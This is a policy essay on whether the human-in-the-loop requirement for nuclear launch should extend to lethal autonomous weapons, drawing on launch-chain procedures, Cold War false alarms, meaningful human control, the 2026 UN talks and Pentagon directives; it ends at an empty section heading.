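# Human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal autonomous decisions: what the nuclear analogy does and does not show

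## Where humans decide in a nuclear launch and in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording follows the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and the Federation of American Scientists published at the time. Governments, military officers and campaigners disagree about what the law should say about such weapons. One proposal would require a human to approve every lethal attack.

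People who favor requiring a human in the loop for lethal decisions often point to nuclear weapons. They argue that if governments will not let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, they should not let one make any decision to kill. Britain, France and the United States declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that artificial intelligence must never replace human judgment in launching a nuclear weapon, as the US general Jack Shanahan recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

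The US government applies different standards to nuclear and autonomous weapons. For nuclear weapons, its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2026). For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's 2012 directive called only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that US officials avoided the phrase "human control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Because the wording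 may change, it matters what the people in each chain actually do.

### The launch chain

The American launch chain, the sequence of people and systems from the first warning of attack to the firing of a weapon, is unusually well documented. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. Human work begins long before the usual starting point, a warning that missiles are on their way.

Before any war begins, military planners pick targets that serve objectives the president has set, and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting short menu of strike options goes in a "black book" that an aide carries near the president at all times. Planners keep the menu current, removing Russian missile silos that Russia has dismantled and adding new ones. These details come from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the fullest recent account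 of the process.

Then comes the warning. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of large rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, divides what follows into four steps:

- surveillance, in which sensors detect and report an event
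- correlation, in which staff combine the sensor data with intelligence
- warning, in which automated displays show the event and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites
- assessment, in which the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, adds a personal judgment of whether the data are valid

All these people must judge whether the attack is real, and they have very little time. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that warning crews must give a preliminary judgment within three minutes of the first reports. Because false alarms have happened, the procedure calls for two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. But the radars cannot detect an intercontinental missile until about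 ten minutes after launch, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a response before radar data arrive.

Officers meanwhile open an emergency conference and add increasingly senior people until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack they would go to the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, explains the options and their consequences, in some exercises in as little as 30 seconds. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others may advise if they are on the line and the president asks. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents over the preceding decade, key advisers often failed to join in time, and sometimes none did. Advisers can make recommendations but cannot veto the president's decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told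 Congress in 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the "chain of command", a distinction that the Congressional Research Service repeats in its summary of launch authority.

The president alone decides whether to launch and with which option. The president can choose an option from the menu, have STRATCOM draw up a new one (feasible in a crisis only for small strikes), or wait. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. After subtracting the time needed for assessment and for sending the order, analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide. Blair puts it at six minutes or less.

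This deadline applies only to the choice to fire before the incoming warheads land. American submarines would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a briefing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher stresses that no rule requires a president to launch on warning. The deadline of a few minutes exists because missile silos and command posts are vulnerable.

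When the president orders a strike, an officer in the Pentagon command center asks for a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to confirm that the speaker is the president. The center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the plan, the time and the codes that the crews need. That takes a minute or two. In underground control centers and on submarines, crews open safes and compare codes. If the codes match, they prepare the missiles and fire at the set time. Land-based missiles could leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives, submarine missiles could launch after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind after launch.

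The crews only have to establish that the order is genuine. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering, then training as a missile officer, asked how he could be sure that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the class and maintained that he had no "need to know" the answer, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) tells the story with open sympathy for Hering. Whether or not one shares that sympathy, the Air Force's reply shows that it treated the merits of the decision, the facts and reasons that would make a particular attack justified or not, as no part of a crew's job.

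Under the voting system for land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch them. If a human decision point is a step that nobody can pass unless a person chooses to let the action continue, then no single crew is one, because at least four of the five would have to refuse to prevent a launch.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that if a president ordered a strike when no attack was under way, officers would have time to ask why, would convene advisers, and would have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Blair finds this unconvincing because the order normally passes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, the STRATCOM commander receives it at the same moment they do, and a message to stop would almost certainly come too late. The Congressional Research Service expects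 that legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order than to outright refusal. Officers can therefore influence a launch, and might do so a great deal in a slow crisis, but the procedure includes no step for them to judge whether the strike is right.

"A human in the loop" covers several different jobs, and official statements differ in which ones they protect. The Posture Review's phrase about "informing and executing" includes the warning staff and the crews as well as the president. Congress, in the defense act for fiscal 2025, stressed "positive human actions in execution" of a presidential decision, which is mostly the crews' work. Replacing the crews with a machine would breach that principle, even though everyone who weighs the launch itself would remain. If software wrote the warning assessment instead, the president would still decide, but based on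 a machine's assessment. Shanahan worries most about this second case, because leaders may not know which parts of the assessment came from AI.

### Always and never

Many people take part in a nuclear launch, but most of them decide very little. The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the Senate the standard explanation in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). Nuclear command has to satisfy two demands at once, which he calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available when the president gives a valid order, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy will be tempted to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority, since one detonation could set off a war that threatens civilization.

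The two demands conflict. Airborne command posts and the rule that two crews out of five are enough to launch serve "always". Codes and locks serve "never", but any of them could fail when the order is real. Giving commanders authority in advance would defeat an enemy who hoped to kill the president first, but it would raise the chance that a confused officer fires on his own. Feaver thinks no balance between the two is permanently right, because technology and adversaries change.

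He also told the senators that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of leaders had understood this to be "foolhardy in the extreme". He granted that people bring risks of their own, but said they also give the system a chance to reduce risks. Supporters of a human requirement for all weapons can fairly cite this, but the dilemma concerns only whether the weapons follow the order. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes it as the requirement that the weapons always launch on a legitimate order and never without a legal one. A system could meet both requirements and still carry out a catastrophic mistake by the president. The only safeguard against that is the president's own judgment, with whatever advice arrives in time.

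The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has a similar slant. Its 2012 guidelines aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks the operators did not intend. That aim does not cover attacks that operators intend but should not carry out.

### The stages of an ordinary strike

Military writers often describe combat as a loop in which someone observes, orients, decides and acts, and this is the loop in "human in the loop". A conventional strike is easier to think of as five stages: find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result. People and machines can divide these stages in many ways, as four kinds of system show.

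| Stage | Remotely piloted drone | Decision-support system | Supervised defensive gun | Weapon that searches an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, using the drone's sensors | Software, from large amounts of data | Radar | The weapon's own sensors |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Software proposes, people may check | Software | Software |
| Decide | A person | A person accepts or rejects the proposal | Software, unless a person stops it | Software |
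| Fire | Crew | Whichever unit gets the order | The gun | The weapon |
| Assess | Crew and analysts | People, often with software | Radar, then the crew | People, afterward |
| Position of the human | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone, and a person chooses each target. That person is in the loop because the attack does not happen without their approval. A person is also formally in the loop with a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or assessments and leaves the decision to a person. A defensive gun such as the Phalanx, which American warships carry against incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire by itself in its automatic mode, because the crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. The crew is on the loop, which means they can watch the gun and stop it. A weapon like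 the Israeli Harpy flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a source that matches its target type. People choose the area and the type of target, but they are out of the loop because they neither approve nor supervise the attack once the weapon is active.

These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Firlej and Taeihagh separate four functions (mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering), each of which can be automatic while the others are not. They describe a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) points out that some weapons could operate without human approval and wait for it only because policy requires them to. A change of orders could therefore take the human out of the loop without any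 change to the machine.

The label "in the loop" is also no guide to how well a person judges. US diplomats said at UN talks on autonomous weapons, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. An officer in the loop who reviews a proposed target might be doing something like the president's job, weighing whether the attack should happen, or might be checking that the proposal came through the proper channel and has the right fields filled in, which is much closer to what a missile crew does.

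Under this scheme, a nuclear missile is not an autonomous weapon. Nobody controls it after launch, and it steers itself, but people choose its aim point beforehand. With a weapon that searches an area, the particular target is determined after the last human act. The real difference between the two is when the target is set, and this supports people who find autonomous weapons troubling in a way that missiles are not.

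But the nuclear rule is also looser than people who cite it tend to assume. Blair estimated in 2018 that American war plans contained more than 1,500 aim points, over 900 of them in Russia. A president with six minutes to decide picks an option whose targets planners chose months or years earlier, and does not review each one. Requiring a person to approve every target would be stricter, in this respect, than what the United States requires of its president.

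### The analogy as an argument

People usually state the nuclear comparison in a sentence or two, so it is hard to see which part a critic disputes. The full argument needs roughly the following steps.

1. A state should launch a nuclear weapon only if a person decides to launch it.
2. The reason is that a launch kills people and nobody can take it back, and that a person can recognize an unjustified attack that a machine would carry out.
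3. An attack by an autonomous weapon also kills people and nobody can take it back, and here too a person can recognize an unjustified attack that the machine would carry out.
4. No other difference between the two cases, such as their scale, their speed or the harm that comes from stopping a justified attack, outweighs this reason.
5. A person whom the rule puts in the loop will actually judge the attack.
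6. A person decides on an attack only by deciding at the time, with that particular attack in view.
7. Therefore armed forces should let a weapon make a lethal attack only if a person decides, at the time, on that particular attack.

Requiring human approval before each attack on people would in effect forbid the autonomous use of any weapon against them, because a weapon that waits for approval no longer fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Supervision would not be enough either, so a defensive gun that fires unless someone stops it would break the rule whenever its target had a crew.

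Premise 1 is the least disputed, and the declarations by nuclear-armed states support it directly, though they give the other premises much less support. Premise 2 assumes a motive that those states may not have. A government could insist on a human decision to keep the president in control of its weapons, without holding any view about what machines can recognize. Premises 5 and 6 usually go unstated, and the launch chain already gives reason to doubt both. The missile crews are in the loop, but the Air Force did not want them to judge the attack. The president does judge it, but chooses among plans whose targets other people selected in advance.

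## The case for extending the nuclear rule to all lethal weapons

Most governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons want a binding treaty, and so do organizations such as Article 36, a small British group that specializes in weapons law; Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war. Most of their reasons have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), for example, lists concerns including human rights law, proliferation, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. Their case connects to the nuclear rule through their objection to "delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", which governments say they will never do with a nuclear launch.

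The argument for extending the rule starts from the risk of machine error. Designers write a machine's rules, or choose its training data, for the situations they expect. In an unexpected situation, the machine still produces an answer, which may be wrong without any sign of it. A person who knows more about the world than the sensors supply has some chance of noticing the error. Since nobody can undo a killing, that person has to check the decision before the weapon fires.

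Supporters can point out that rivals who agree on little else already accept human control of their most destructive weapons, so a government would not be naive to accept it for less destructive ones. They also want a clear line because, if governments allow a little autonomy, each army will find good reasons for slightly more, and no single step will clearly be the one to refuse. Many supporters add that a machine that kills a person violates that person's dignity, even if the machine never makes a mistake.

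The evidence that people notice what machines miss comes mostly from the Cold War.

### The false alarms

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new missile-warning satellites indicated a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Relations with Washington were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported that it was false. He could not fire any weapons himself, but his superiors would have had only minutes to act on his answer.

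He explained why in interviews years later, including one with the Washington Post in 1999. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be enormous, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the satellite system well, including that the military had put it into service before it was ready. Colleagues who watched the satellites' optical images could not make out any rockets, and ground radar did not confirm an attack in the minutes that followed. He was still far from certain, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

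Petrov's reasons all concerned whether the attack was real. A real attack would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, and radar would have picked them up. An officer who refused to pass on any alarm out of horror at nuclear war would have stopped this one too, but he would also have stopped a true warning.

The American alarms involved teams following a procedure. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data for a simulated attack had got into a live warning computer.

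On June 3, 1980, a display at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon about 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the officers in charge doubted the alarm because the numbers kept changing, the displays in different command centers did not match, and NORAD's sensors had detected no launches. A failed 46-cent computer chip had been replacing zeros with twos in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

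The story of Vasili Arkhipov is less certain. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and the boat surfaced. Other veterans have disputed how close Savitsky came to firing, and Orlov did not record what Arkhipov argued. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired past it, which a captain could have mistaken for an attack. In both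 versions, as in Petrov's case, the doubt was about whether the attack was real, but Arkhipov had no better information than his captain.

Four successes are a small sample. Even if people in such positions failed half the time, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four would get it right. The selection of cases is another problem, because if a failure had started a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to count it. The record would therefore look much the same whether people are reliable or have merely been lucky. It is also unclear whether each person was the last barrier, since Petrov's superiors would have had the radar data too.

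People also caused some of the danger. In 1979, staff rather than sensors caused the false alarm, by running an exercise program on a computer that should have been showing live data. On B-59, no machine raised an alarm. An exhausted captain drew the wrong conclusion, and his colleagues talked him out of it. The B-59 case is a good reason to involve more than one person, but it does not show that people judge better than machines.

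Treaty supporters reasonably answer that human review can help even when people are unreliable, as long as they fail in different ways from machines. A person who catches only half of a machine's errors still halves the number that get through, provided that person does not simply accept whatever the machine shows. The famous cases cannot show how many justified attacks the person would also stop, because all the alarms were false.

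Petrov also had a general reason to doubt the alarm. A surprise nuclear attack was so unlikely on any given night that an alarm was far more likely to be false than true. An officer who receives a list of proposed targets during a battle has no such reason, because many of the targets will be real. The officer can find the wrong ones only by checking each one.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

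Rival powers largely accept human control of nuclear weapons, but their statements differ in what they cover. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements by country. The table lists the main statements, along with the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

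| Date | Who | Commitment or demand | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Britain, France, United States | "human control and involvement" for all critical actions | Informing and executing decisions |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions | Informing and executing decisions |
| September 2024 | Participants in the Seoul summit on military AI | "human control and involvement" for all critical actions | Informing and executing decisions |
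| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" | Executing the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | China | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" | Nuclear command, control and communications |
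| February 2026 | India | Decisions "will remain under human control" | The decision |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop", "in all cases" | Informing and executing decisions |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | The nuclear field in general |

Pakistan has also supported the principle, and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

The American wording is unusually broad. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* covers actions "critical to informing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, which includes the work of the warning staff. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

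But the government has not said publicly what a person must do to be in the loop while informing a decision. The promise might mean that a person checks every important assessment, or only that people work somewhere in the process. It cannot mean that people do this work without AI. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret large streams of data. Experts at a Washington meeting that February agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They saw much less risk in using it for research than for advice on decisions, where some thought the risk extreme. One panelist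 valued the slowness of human channels because it gives diplomats time to calm a crisis. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, since the nuclear powers have agreed on no definitions and no way to enforce it.

The effect of extending the rule depends heavily on which wording is used. If armies applied the Biden–Xi wording to an ordinary strike, a person would have to decide on the attack. Under the Posture Review's wording, a person would also have to take part in every step critical to informing that decision, including identifying the target, a task armies are handing to decision-support systems.

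Nuclear-armed states have also resisted attempts by others to hold them to the principle. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on December 1, 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' summary, it demanded continued human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against it. The United States voted no. It had objected to a separate resolution on military AI as a step toward "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

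The vote suggests that these governments prefer to commit to human control on their own terms. It does not prove that they reject human control, because the resolution begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons offers an absolute guarantee against their use, a statement nuclear-armed states have their own reasons to dislike. The United States repeated its promise five months later.

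REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024), the document from the Seoul summit, poses a harder problem for the argument. Participants called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. For military AI in general, including the use of force, they asked only for "appropriate human involvement". Governments that accepted both sentences could have applied the nuclear standard to all weapons, but did not. Even the stronger sentence is not binding, and China did not sign the document, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

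Some official statements, including China's 2025 wording, are not limited to nuclear weapons. Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it considered human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But in the same comment it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

The record supports the claim that rivals can agree on human control, at least where the wording is loose and each side would probably keep humans in control anyway. It offers little evidence that they believe the same reason requires human control of every weapon.

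### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked what kind of control would count. It called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Diplomats took up the phrase at the UN talks that began the following year, partly because it let them discuss what people must keep doing without first agreeing on which machines to ban.

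The fullest early account is a 2016 briefing paper for those talks. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, begin from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any real sense. Richard Moyes is managing partner of Article 36, so the paper is a good guide to what the phrase's inventors had in mind. The authors list four elements:

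- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can find out what it is doing and why.
- Users have accurate information about the result they want, about how the technology works and about the setting in which it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time.
- People are accountable for the outcome, and know beforehand that they will be.

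This standard is looser than a rule that a person must approve every attack, because the person who starts the process need not see each target. Someone who sends a well-understood weapon to search a small area for a short time, with current knowledge of what is there, might meet it. Roff and Moyes even allow the timely intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". The standard is also stricter, because a person who approves every target on a screen without understanding any of them would fail it while satisfying a simple in-the-loop rule.

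Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others under limits on their targets and on the area, duration and situations of their use. For weapons that attack people, this has nearly the same effect as extending the nuclear rule. But the ICRC would allow a defensive gun to shoot down missiles under supervision and limits, whereas a strict approval rule would require a human decision on each shot.

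The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument for a clear line in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that enemies who cannot negotiate in the middle of a war can still recognize a limit such as no poison gas at all, whereas a limit of some gas raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Treaty supporters can make the same argument about autonomy, because a phrase like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

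But meaningful human control is also a matter of degree. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the word "meaningful" mainly marks a need for further definition, and that where to draw the line will be a political decision. The simplest rule would require a person to press a button before each attack, but the phrase was meant to exclude that empty gesture. A rule that requires the person to understand the attack is no longer simple, because it has to specify how much information and time the person needs.

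Schelling's comparison has another difficulty. Both sides can usually find out whether someone has used gas, but they cannot easily tell from the wreckage whether a person approved a strike. A military could also remove the approval step by changing its orders or a software setting. The nuclear rule is similarly hard to verify, since no outsider checks who takes part in a launch decision. It may survive because every leader has a strong interest in keeping personal control of the arsenal. A commander whose drones lose their radio link under jamming has an incentive to let them strike without approval. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people comes closest to a rule whose violation others could detect, but investigators would still have to establish whether the weapon or its operator chose the target.

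### The Geneva talks and the British proposal

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules.

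In June 2026 governments also met for a separate UN discussion of military AI as a whole, the first of its kind (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The expert group on autonomous weapons finished three years of work on September 5. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, welcomed a consensus of 128 states (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch called the group's report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules (*UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

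Supporters put their hopes in the treaty's review conference that November. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, argued that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, but that states still had time to act. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On November 18, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) also urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

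The conference ended on Saturday, November 21, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Supporters of a treaty first sought a binding protocol, then retreated to "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

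States now have until 2028 to agree on the instrument by consensus, and have not decided whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists quoted in the report accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries had promised human control of nuclear weapons earlier that year. Neither had accepted that this promise implied anything about other weapons, though supporters of extending the rule can call that inconsistent.

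Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI is used for good purposes and kept out of the wrong hands.

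Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement does not mention weapons. The standard that humans be able to step in when something goes wrong is also closer to supervision than to approval, so an army that kept its operators only on the loop could claim to meet it.

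## The case that nuclear launch is an exception

Russia and the United States promise human control of nuclear weapons but resist a general rule for autonomous weapons. These positions are inconsistent only if nuclear launch and the use of autonomous weapons share the features that make a human check worth having, and there is a good case that they do not.

A check can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful pass lets an unjustified attack through, and a wrongful block stops a justified one. Delay counts as a block if the chance to attack has gone by the time the person agrees. If only these errors mattered, requiring approval would pay off when

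*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *L*

Here *q* is the share of proposed attacks that are unjustified, *c* is the chance that the person stops an unjustified attack, and *H* is the harm that attack would have done. *b* is the chance that the person stops a justified attack or delays it too long, and *L* is the resulting loss. The inequality leaves out dignity and responsibility, so it does not address the view that a machine should never kill a person, however well it performs.

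Nearly every term favors a human check on nuclear launch. A warning of surprise attack is far more likely to be false than true, so *q* is high. *H* may be millions of deaths. *L* is fairly small for a country whose submarines could still retaliate the next day. Even a person who caught only one unjustified launch in ten would therefore be well worth having.

Requiring human approval for an ordinary strike could reduce or increase the total harm. Suppose that one proposed target in ten is wrong, that the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and that review loses one good target in five. Approval then reduces harm only if a wrongful strike does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a missed target. A wrongful strike might be that much worse when the target is a house in a city, but not when it is a gun that is shelling friendly troops.

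The table compares a nuclear launch with an ordinary attack on the ground. It also includes the interception of an incoming missile, because opponents of a general approval rule often use that example.

| | Nuclear launch | Attack on a ground target | Interception of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it arises | Never in war since 1945 | Many times a day in a large war | Rarely, then perhaps dozens of times in minutes |
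| Harm from one error | Up to millions of deaths, and perhaps a wider nuclear war | Usually a few deaths, sometimes hundreds | Usually a wasted interceptor, at worst an aircraft full of people |
| Time available | Under ten minutes to fire before enemy warheads land, otherwise hours or more | Seconds to days | Seconds to minutes |
| Who decides | In the United States, the president alone | Officers of many ranks | The crew, or a commander who sets the system's rules beforehand |
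| Whether communications hold | Governments pay for several backup channels | Jamming often cuts the link to a drone | Usually, since a ship carries its own radar and launchers |
| Whether waiting is safe | Usually, if submarines would survive | Often for a building, seldom for a moving vehicle | No |
| Cost of a wrongful block | A late reply, or none if no weapons survive | The target escapes and may kill someone | The ship or city that the missile was aimed at |

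Speed is a weaker argument for treating nuclear launch as an exception than it first appears. A president who wants to fire before enemy warheads land has less time than many officers have for an ordinary strike, yet nobody concludes that a machine should make the president's decision. The ground-attack column also covers very different cases. When analysts have watched a house for a week, the attacker has plenty of time and working communications, and loses little by asking for approval. The case for an exception does not justify skipping approval there.

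Communications are a better argument for treating nuclear launch as an exception. A government can afford to protect one launch chain with aircraft, satellites and buried cables, but not the link to every cheap drone. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, describes an American program called CODE, in which one person supervises a group of drones that act more autonomously as jamming gets worse. If each drone had to wait for permission, an enemy could stop the group from attacking by jamming its communications.

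### What American policy requires

The United States already treats nuclear launch as an exception. In February 2026 a senior defense official told the Washington Post that a human remains in the loop for "all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, under the title *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area, hours and type of target, and then let the weapon search within those limits.

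The directive relies on senior officials to review each type of weapon twice. Under the Department of Defense's January 2023 version, the undersecretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before troops receive it, the policy undersecretary, the vice chairman and the undersecretary for acquisition must approve it again. If the military later makes substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets, the reviews start over.

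Tests must also give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop the attack or get input from its operator. Senior officials therefore judge the type of weapon and a commander judges the mission, but nobody has to judge each individual attack.

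One exemption from the senior review covers supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the weapons target equipment rather than people. The Pentagon thus places the fewest restrictions on the weapons in the table's last column.

Campaigners dislike the directive for its vagueness. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 text was the first major update since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the update kept the phrase about appropriate levels without clarifying what it means. People who think the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon see the vagueness as partly deliberate. But it also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

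Policy changed in 2026, though mostly outside the directive. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". US law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that signs agrees that the military may use its AI in them. In June President Trump ordered an update of the directive, due in September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

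On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission statement covers building unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply with industry and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention human judgment. The command could still greatly affect human control, because a force with far more drones than operators has to choose between approving each attack and using all its drones.

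### Defenses too fast for approval

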